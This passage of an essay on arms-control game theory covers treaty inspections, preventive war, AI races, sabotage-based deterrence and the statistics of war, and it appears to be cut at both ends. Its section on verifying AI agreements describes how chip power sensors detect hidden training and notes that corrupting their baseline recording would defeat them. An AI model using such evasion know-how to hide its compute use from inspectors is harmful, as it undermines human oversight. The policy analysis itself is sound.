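| A doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| A inspects | −1, 0 | −5, −6 |

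If B always complied, A would stop paying for inspections, and B could then cheat safely. If A always inspected, B would always comply, and A would be wasting its money. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. A inspects a quarter of the time, so B gains nothing on average by cheating. B cheats one time in six, so the average benefit of an inspection to A equals its cost.

Harsher penalties don't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If B's loss when caught doubles from 6 to 12, A inspects only one time in seven, and B still cheats one time in six. Halving the cost of inspections, however, halves how often B cheats.

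A does much better if it can bind itself in advance. Suppose the treaty obliges A to inspect 30 per cent of the time, at random. B then expects to lose by cheating, so it never cheats. A loses an average of 0.3 points through inspections, compared with about 1.7 points without the obligation. This is a good argument for writing a fixed number of inspections into a treaty instead of leaving the decision to each year's budget.

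A right to inspect that nobody exercises may deter very little. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any other member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The members may all have been honest, or they may have thought that making the demand would do them more harm than good.

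### Inspections that help an enemy

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that money is seldom the obstacle to arms control. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its income on armed forces in 2016, and inspectors cost very little by comparison. They find the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because an honest country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

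In their model, A monitors and B decides whether to arm. B keeps a deal only if A is likely enough to catch it cheating. If inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, some deal would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, cheating would leave both sides as they would have been without a deal, while complying would save them both the cost of arms.

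But inspectors also learn where things are and how well guards protect them. Suppose B has 40 hidden missiles and needs 20 to survive an attack, and A can destroy any missile whose site it knows. B can safely show inspectors at most 20 sites. If A needs to see 15 sites to be confident that B isn't cheating, the two can make a deal. If A needs to see 25, they can't, even if both are honest and prefer a treaty to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

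They test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection.

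In the most painful example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. That office was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. Saddam's refusal was also reasonable, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

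During the Cold War, talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

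The Iraqi case is persuasive because captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The wider claim is harder to judge. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of this arming the trade-off caused. Negotiations usually fail for several reasons. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to a deal.

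Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted outsider could inspect each country and report only whether it was complying. C is the obvious outsider for A and B, but it is also their rival and would learn where both keep their missiles. The three would do better with inspectors from beyond the inland sea, or with sensors that reveal as little as the one at the factory gate.

A country that detects cheating also has to act on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, contends that the US government is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, better satellites may not help much, because a cheater gains as much from a violation that its rival ignores for five years as from one that its rival takes five years to find.

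### Whether third parties remember

C can strengthen a treaty between A and B by punishing whichever of them cheats. Suppose each pair of countries plays its own prisoner's dilemma. If A cheats B and only B responds, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating. If C also stops cooperating with A, A still gains 2 points once but loses 4 in every later year, so a discount factor of one third is enough. But if A cheats both B and C in the same year, it gains 4 points and loses 4 in every later year, which returns the threshold to 0.5.

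C can do this only if it knows what A did. Economists have studied this problem mostly in communities where people keep meeting new partners, as traders do. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024) summarises earlier findings that small communities can cooperate even when nobody knows anyone else's history. One deterrent is contagion, in which someone who is cheated cheats their next partner, who does the same, until cooperation collapses for everyone, including the original cheater. Large communities need some record of what people have done.

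Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that adding a few people who follow a fixed habit, whatever the consequences for themselves, is enough to break both contagion and several subtler schemes. They then ask what kind of record would still work if each player sees a few of a partner's past actions.

Whether a good record is worth having depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, attacking instead of holding back gains 2 points against a peaceful partner and 1 point against an aggressive one. A player who holds back therefore gives up fewer points when the partner is likely to attack. Players end up holding back more against partners with bad records than against those with good ones, so cooperation can't last. If a player who holds back loses 10 points when attacked, holding back gives up fewer points against peaceful partners, and a good record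 becomes worth having.

In Heller and Mohlin's analysis, a record that shows only how a player treated cooperating partners can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. Players can then retaliate against attackers without damaging their own reputations. A, B and C could keep a similar register of who broke the peace, without counting later reprisals as offences.

It also matters who keeps the register. In Pei's model, players can delete entries about themselves, much as a restaurant might bribe a customer to remove a bad review. Pei proves that players who live long enough will then almost never cooperate, however patient they are. A player who can delete bad entries can always keep its present reputation, so its prospects never get worse. Others can reward it for cooperating only by improving its prospects, and they can do that only a limited number of times before its reputation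 can't improve further. After that it has no reason to cooperate, and a long-lived player would spend most of its life in that position.

Pei finds that players with medium lifespans can sustain some cooperation, but only if they give up less by holding back against an attacker than against a peaceful partner. Heller and Mohlin's players needed the opposite when they saw only each other's past actions. A large first-strike advantage can therefore make a reputation valuable when records are complete but useless when players edit their own.

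Pei's result may be a problem for A, B and C, because countries last a long time and like to choose what they disclose. But Pei's players meet strangers and can't tell how many entries are missing from a record. If the treaty requires a yearly report on each country, A and C will notice that B's report for last year is missing. The three can avoid much of the problem by having inspectors publish on a fixed date, whether or not the inspected country agrees.

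### Checking agreements about AI

Researchers are working out how rival countries could verify limits on AI development. They concentrate on computing power, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. Inspectors must check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has a large hidden one. The paper describes six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies. Baker and colleagues think these could eventually give countries real confidence that their rivals are complying, but expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers have built and tested them properly.

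Detection at a declared site could be very fast. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor on the power supply of a single AI chip to look for training hidden among permitted work. In the main test, the sensor caught every hidden episode, typically within seconds. It compares the current with an earlier recording of honest work, so an operator who corrupts that recording can defeat it. Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone leave room for a great deal of hidden work, though much less if inspectors have further rights, such as the right to rerun the declared work themselves.

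Hidden sites are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Sales records and similar sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If a country were hiding its chips, they could not rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000. The satellite estimate comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

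Limits on research would be even harder to check. Scher reports that about half of the new techniques behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, too few for any known method to find reliably. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, which makes their work easier to notice. Many of the 28 possible measures Scher lists rely on people, such as interviews, auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. These will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a copied program is easier to hide than a team of scientists.

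The trade-off between transparency and security applies here too, because a data centre holds the models and code its owner most wants to protect. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test would reveal a dangerous AI system in advance.

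Engineers are looking for ways to check a data centre without exposing its contents. One option is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps its work hidden even from its owner and can provide evidence of what it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing versions don't yet cover work spread across many chips, which includes all frontier training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre, using equipment that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspections would make an early agreement possible, but only between countries willing to let a rival's inspectors into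 their data centres.

Detecting cheating quickly matters as much as detecting it accurately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development while one is six months behind. If the one behind secretly carries on, the other must find out and restart its own programme before its rival catches up. In Gan's example, cooperating is worth 2.5 points to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 points if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, because the two countries then race openly. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter it.

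The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years later. Inspectors therefore have to look harder to keep the same chance of catching it in time, which costs more. After about 19 months in the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

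These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The 32 per cent chance is enough to deter a government that weighs its gains and losses, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

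## Whether peace survives shifts in power

Even if A, B and C could see everything their neighbours did, a shift in power could still lead to war. If B's economy is growing faster than A's, A can estimate how many missiles B will be able to afford in ten years, and it may decide to fight while it can still win, which would be a preventive war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one.

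In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) quotes Taylor but argues that a rival's growth can't by itself explain a war. While the rival is still weak, it has every reason to avoid a war, so it could offer the other country concessions now and more later. To explain the war, one has to show why the two countries can't agree on such a deal.

### The deal that should exist

Fearon starts from the premise that war wastes resources. Suppose two countries are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ of what they are fighting over, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* −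 *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ. If A becomes stronger, it can demand more, but some deal still suits both.

Fearon considers three reasons why two sides might fail to reach a peaceful settlement. The least convincing, in his view, is that some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes claim. In principle the princes could take turns, draw lots or pay each other off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) goes further, arguing that war over an indivisible prize is a destructive lottery, so both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds. The problem is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

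Another reason is that countries can't credibly share everything they know about their own strength. If each side in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would demand at least $80. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses. But the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

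Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that conditions like these are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell argues that secrets are a poor explanation for wars that last years, since both sides learn a great deal about each other by fighting. Secrets also don't explain 1939 well, because Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. For such cases Powell prefers Fearon's remaining explanation, the commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the deal.

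### A promise that B would break

Suppose countries A and B share a resource worth 1 point a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, all years together are worth 10 points today. A would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year on its chance will be 0.4. The winner of a war keeps the whole resource permanently, and each side loses 1 point by fighting. Both countries know all of this.

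| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| War next year, valued at that time | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| A lasting deal that gives A 0.7 points a year | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The lasting deal is better for both than a war this year. But next year B will be able to get 5 points by fighting, and the deal will still be worth only 3 to it, so B will demand new terms. If B can make a final offer, it will concede only 0.3 points a year, just enough to keep a weakened A from fighting. That is worth 3 points in total after discounting. Even if A takes the entire resource this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7 points, to A. War is worth 6.0, so A attacks.

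B might promise A more, but A can't believe a promise that leaves B with less than the 5 points it could win by fighting. A can therefore count on at most the other 5. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5 points, which is still less than war.

The declining country in this example fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later. Neither country is greedy, mistaken or unsure of the other's intentions, and Fearon stresses that the declining country doesn't have to fear an attack. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders expected Russia to keep growing stronger and to press its interests in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but didn't cause the war on its own, because they seem to have hoped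 at first that Russia would back down.

### How large and how fast

Powell's condition for war compares two quantities. One is the rise in what the growing country can secure by fighting, with next year's figure discounted to today. The other is what the two countries would save by not fighting. If *M* is what each can secure by war, fighting is unavoidable when

δ*M*ᵦ(next year) − *M*ᵦ(now) > total − [*M*ₐ(now) + *M*ᵦ(now)]

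In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 5 − 2, or 2.5, and the right side is 10 − 8, or 2. If A's chance of winning fell from 70 per cent to 46 per cent instead of 40 per cent, the left side would be just below 2, and B could make an offer that A would believe.

Whether peace survives depends on how fast power shifts as well as how far. Suppose A's chance still falls to 40 per cent, but by ten percentage points a year for three years. B could let A have the whole resource for those three years and half of it afterwards. This would be worth about 6.4 points to A, slightly more than war, and B would have no reason to break the arrangement at any stage. A slower decline therefore makes peace possible, but only if B concedes nearly everything it can.

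Patience makes peace harder to keep here, as it did when one party could eliminate another. If each side always loses the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by going to war, A and B can avoid war only when their discount factor is 0.8 or lower. The more patient A is, the more it cares about all the years in which B will be stronger, so a large payment this year is less likely to satisfy it.

Powell shows that two other dangers have the same source. When A decides not to strike first, it gives B the chance to do so, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A concession with military value can also shift power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

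For very patient countries, the threshold is the same whether the chance of winning changes because of a rival's growth, the difference between striking first and being struck, or the loss of a single mountain pass. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource, peace fails once that change exceeds 25 percentage points. Smaller concessions need not lead to war, because the two sides can adjust their terms a little at a time.

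B can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European powers once practised "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon suggests that this made preventive war against the winner less attractive. On the inland sea, B might share a new missile technology with A, or delay deploying it until A caught up.

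C can also help. If A knew that C would take its side whenever B demanded too much, A's chance of winning a future war might never fall below 46 per cent, and it could safely wait. But A has to be sure of C's help years in advance, and C has the same difficulty as B in committing to what it will do later.

Sometimes the danger comes from inside a country. Powell describes a faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. A treaty would leave the country as a whole better off, but the faction prefers a large share of what survives the war to a small share of everything. To accept a treaty, it would need its opponents at home to promise to look after it once it lost office, and they can't make that promise binding.

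A country may also tire of paying to deter a rival, even if deterrence works. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. He added that they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. Eisenhower never started one, which suggests that a leader can feel this temptation and not act on it.

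### How fighting can end the problem

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and found that 67 ended short of total military victory. Such an ending is hard to explain if a commitment problem caused the war, since the stronger side could still break any settlement. Their model is meant to explain how such a war can end before one side is destroyed.

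In the model, a war is a series of battles. Before each battle, the two sides can divide everything they have, including the disputed prize, and then each decides whether to fight. Every battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, and the other then takes what is left. A side that attacks while the other is keeping the peace cannot collapse in that battle. Each side therefore has to deter a surprise attack by threatening a long and destructive war.

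Let *p* be the chance that a battle causes a collapse, and *T* the number of battles that the two sides' combined resources could pay for. Peace is impossible when

*p*²(*T* − 1) + (1 − *p*)^*T* > 1

If *p* is 30 per cent, that is true whenever *T* is 12 or more. Two sides that start with enough for 15 battles must fight at least four before they can settle. By then, fighting has destroyed enough of the prize to solve the commitment problem, because a surprise attack would win less and each further battle would use up a larger share of what remains. About three times in four, however, one side will collapse before they can settle.

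Settling early is also difficult. The threat to fight to the end makes peace safe, but neither side fully believes the other's threat, because both know they would rather make peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that peace is possible only at particular moments, and that both sides may end up with less than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

The shift in power in this model comes from surprise, though the modelers expect similar results when it comes from growth because the mechanism is the same. The model is a good account of why exhausted enemies make peace. It offers little reassurance to A, B and C, because their missiles could do as much damage in an afternoon as many battles, with no pause for talks.

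### When a rival chooses to grow

This section has so far treated B's growth as given. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on which shifts in power are large and fast enough to risk war. They argue that most such shifts result from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If A can detect the programme in time, it can threaten to attack, and B will do better not to start. If A can't detect it, B may be tempted to finish a weapon before A finds out. A may then attack on suspicion alone, even if B is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro think the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern.

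Several writers expect a race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to produce the largest and fastest shift in power. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both of Fearon's main explanations to it. Satellites can't show what programs run in a rival's data centres, and companies may keep their best systems to themselves. More seriously, Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then make it keep its earlier promises, even if it had sincerely meant to share the benefits.

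The earlier example shows how much peace depends on whether such a country would still have to fear retaliation. Suppose B is about to develop superintelligence and would then be certain to win a war. A's chance of winning this year is still 0.7.

| Cost of war to each side this year | Cost of war to B afterwards | War this year, to A | Best peace A can believe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
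| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When war does little damage, as in the first row, A attacks, and would do so even with only a 30 per cent chance of winning. In the second row, each side can ruin much of what they are fighting over, and A does better to wait because B will still have reason to offer generous terms. In the last row, superintelligence will let B disarm A without suffering any damage, so A attacks this year, even though the war will be as destructive as in the second row.

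Some of Delaney's readers doubted that the last row would apply. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because reliably destroying a country's ability to retaliate is difficult. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a useful commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually, as those of computers did. If they are right, rivals will have time to adjust. But a government that expects a decisive advantage has the same reason to attack whether or not it is right.

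### The case against racing

Some Americans argue that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the assumptions behind this argument also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished. A limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles might seem less risky to China than waiting.

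They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a flaw. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need too much power and too many chips and people to hide. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to make the system safe. Spying doesn't remove the dilemma, because China will keep up if it can steal the research and will have more reason to attack if it can't.

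Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

That low threshold depends on giving a lone winner a payoff of only 2. Katzke and Futerman justify this low payoff by citing the dangers of war, of losing control of the system, and of giving a few people at home overwhelming power. A government that dismissed those dangers might value winning alone at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. They also admit that a frightened government might race despite knowing the dangers. If the United States thought building superintelligence carried a 10 per cent risk of disaster, but holding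 back carried a 20 per cent risk of China getting there first, it would build. Restraint becomes the better choice only if something, such as inspections, brings the risk of China getting there first below the risk of disaster from building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that the threat of attack could make relations between rivals more stable. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, under which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to disrupt. A saboteur could start with spying and hidden interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres.

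This is close to the case in which A can see B's weapons programme and deters it by threatening to attack. A threat of sabotage should be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur acts beforehand to protect itself, while retaliation may be pointless by the time it is due. But the saboteur also has to judge when a rival has gone too far, and it can get this wrong.

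To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell one another which projects would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They don't expect the arrangement to last for decades.

Critics doubt that deterrence by mutual sabotage would work even for a short time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that, compared with nuclear weapons, AI development lacks clear red lines, good visibility, a reliable way to identify the attacker, and a sure ability to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, accepts that rivals will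 have reason to sabotage one another but questions whether they could monitor the red lines, or whether sabotage would stop a project for long.

These problems make one another worse. If A sets its red line early, it will threaten ordinary research that B does not intend to give up. If A sets the line late, a small intelligence error could mean that B has already crossed it. Sabotage that delays B by six months leaves A with the same decision six months later, against a rival that has hidden its computers better. With three countries, C could damage B's data centres and let A take the blame.

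Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect governments to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and think the right measures can channel that impulse into deterrence. This is a fair reply to critics who would prefer a world without such threats, but a weaker one to those who doubt that the threats would deter. If a state has unclear red lines and poor intelligence, it will still be inclined to sabotage its rival, but the rival won't know how to avoid provoking it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the possible targets include power supplies as well as computers, so a misjudged attack could look much like the start of a war.

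### Machines that could make promises binding

Advanced AI might also give A and B a way to bind their future selves, which they otherwise lack. The great powers have never trusted a world body with their weapons, but A and B might trust an AI system with theirs if they could satisfy themselves that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely.

Such a system could deal with both of Fearon's main explanations for war. A and B could each show it military secrets they would never show each other, and it could work out terms without revealing those secrets. It could also punish whichever country broke the terms. In the worked example, it would enforce the deal that gives A 0.7 points a year, so A would get 7 points instead of 6 and B would get 3 instead of 2. Even countries with completely opposed aims could agree to a lottery weighted by their strength, unless one of them valued the other's losses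 for their own sake.

The first agreements might cover only a few weapons. But a country satisfied with a deal has reason to want it permanent, so small agreements could grow quickly into a joint authority over all serious weapons, a singleton created by consent. The terms would reflect how strong each party was when it signed. If the AI systems served political leaders rather than their countries, the leaders could divide the benefits among themselves and leave everyone else with no way to change the arrangement.

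A and B would first have to trust the enforcer, but engineers can't reliably predict what an AI system will do by examining its internal workings. If the two countries built one together, either might hide a flaw in it. Supporters reply that the system only has to be a better prospect than war or submission, and that governments already dependent on AI to run their armies might not find the step so strange.

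The more serious objection is that fear may lead one party to attack before the parties can reach an agreement. Faster progress in AI makes a deal more valuable, but it also makes shifts in power larger and quicker, and leaves less time to negotiate. The enforcer has to be working before B grows strong, because a strong B has no reason to accept 3 points from the enforcer when it could win 5 by fighting. If the enforcer takes two years to build and test, and B's rise takes one, A has the same reason to attack as before.

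A and B would also have to hand over their missiles a few at a time, as in gradual disarmament, so that neither was ever at the other's mercy. If they left C out, the enforcer would control the missiles of both C's neighbours. That would be a large and sudden shift in power against C, which would then have reason to attack before A and B finished building the enforcer.

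## How long such a peace can last: the historical record

Even if war among A, B and C is unlikely in any one year, the risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a catastrophic war is always 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent. The table shows the chance of at least one such war.

| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
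|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Always 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% in the first decade, 1/2% in the next, then 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 10% | 25% | 41% |

At any constant risk, war is certain eventually, and cutting the risk to a tenth only makes the peace last about ten times as long. If the risk halves every decade, the total chance of war over all time is about 18 per cent, so the three countries will probably avoid the war. For a lasting peace, A, B and C need to keep reducing the risk, and do so quickly enough. In the last row, the risk falls for ever, but too slowly for the yearly risks to have a finite sum, so war is still certain eventually, though it could take millions of years.

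### What decades without a great war can show

No two great powers have fought a major war since 1945, or since 1953 if one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. Historians call this the long peace. In the century after 1815, European great powers went to war with each other in 1854, 1859, 1866 and 1870, a rate of about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of having no such war in the 73 years from 1953 to 2026 would be about 5 per cent.

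This suggests that the risk has fallen but doesn't show how far. The chance of 73 quiet years is 48 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. The evidence for a fall is also weaker than it looks, because the four earlier wars came within seventeen years of each other, and clustered wars leave longer gaps than evenly scattered ones. People also chose to study the years since 1953 because they already knew them to be peaceful.

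Statisticians have tried to get more cases by counting deaths in all wars between states. But war sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous wars are rare but much more common than ordinary wars would suggest. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) fits a formula to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The formula implies that about 30 per cent of these wars kill at least ten times that number, and about 3 per cent kill at least a thousand times as many.

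Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a heavy-tailed distribution with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could walk past thousands of the short people and wrongly conclude that there were no giants left. Similarly, a few decades with only small wars are weak evidence about the chance of a huge one.

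In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether the long peace is more than such a run, using records of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, those in the deadliest quarter, began about once every 6 years up to 1939 and once every 13 years afterwards. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the years in which wars began but drawing their sizes at random from the whole period. Of these histories, 62 per cent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939.

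Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before chance became an unlikely explanation. In the Nautilus interview *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that information about who fought, where and why might shorten it. The test doesn't use that information, so it treats the Iran–Iraq War like a war between superpowers. It makes a dramatic change in war as a whole unlikely, but it can't rule out a real fall in the risk of great-power war.

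Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including mass killings by dictators. They found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts since 1500. They argued that past averages understate the danger, because the worst possible war hasn't happened yet. By their estimate, the true average death toll of the largest conflicts, adjusted for today's population, is about twice the average in the historical record.

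In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states used force against each other more often during the Cold War and less often after it. He found no decline in how deadly wars become once they start.

Other researchers do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for shifts in the pattern of war deaths without choosing any date in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, whether or not they adjusted for world population, and others around the 1830s and 1994. They also recount Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker's objection that nobody can rule out a change without directly comparing the years before and after the Second World War. Spagat and a colleague later made that comparison and found a change under some definitions of a large war.

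Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle has fallen since 1947, but no decline in the raw sizes of wars. Clauset warns that dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. The shift around 1950 may also mark the end of an unusually violent period rather than the start of an unusually peaceful one.

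### The Concert of Europe

The Concert of Europe resembles A, B and C more closely than the whole world's wars do. After defeating Napoleon, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed in 1815 to meet regularly, and they admitted France in 1818. The five had no court and no joint army. They expected one another to consult in a crisis, to take no territory in Europe without the others' consent, and to avoid humiliating a fellow great power.

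Belgium's revolt against Dutch rule in 1830 showed how the five great powers could keep the peace. France was tempted to gain from the revolt, and Russia wanted to help the Dutch king. Instead, representatives of all five met in London and agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium. When a French army marched in the next year to drive out Dutch troops, the other powers pressed France to withdraw, and it did. Luck helped too, because a revolt in Poland was keeping the Russian army busy.

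The five powers avoided war with each other for 39 years. Jervis argued in *From Balance to Concert* (1985) that concerts form after a great war against a state seeking dominance, and weaken as the memory of that war fades. Events in Europe fit this account. The revolutions of 1848 helped bring new leaders to power, including Napoleon III of France, who wanted glory abroad. In 1853 Russia occupied Ottoman lands on the Danube. The other powers drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted, but the Ottomans insisted on changes. By the spring of 1854, Britain and France were fighting Russia in the Crimean War.

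The war also made the great powers less willing to step in when one of them attacked another. Russia resented Austria for siding against it, so it stood aside when France attacked Austria's position in Italy in 1859 and when Prussia defeated Austria in 1866. After Prussia beat France in 1871, the European great powers kept the peace with one another for 43 years, until 1914.

Historians disagree about how much credit the Concert deserves for the peace. Paul Schroeder argued in *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994) that statesmen had learned to replace competition with shared rules. Sceptics credit exhaustion, or the strength of Britain and Russia. Either way, all five powers survived the Crimean War and could try again to keep the peace, but A, B and C might not be able to after a missile war.

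### Fights and false alarms among nuclear states

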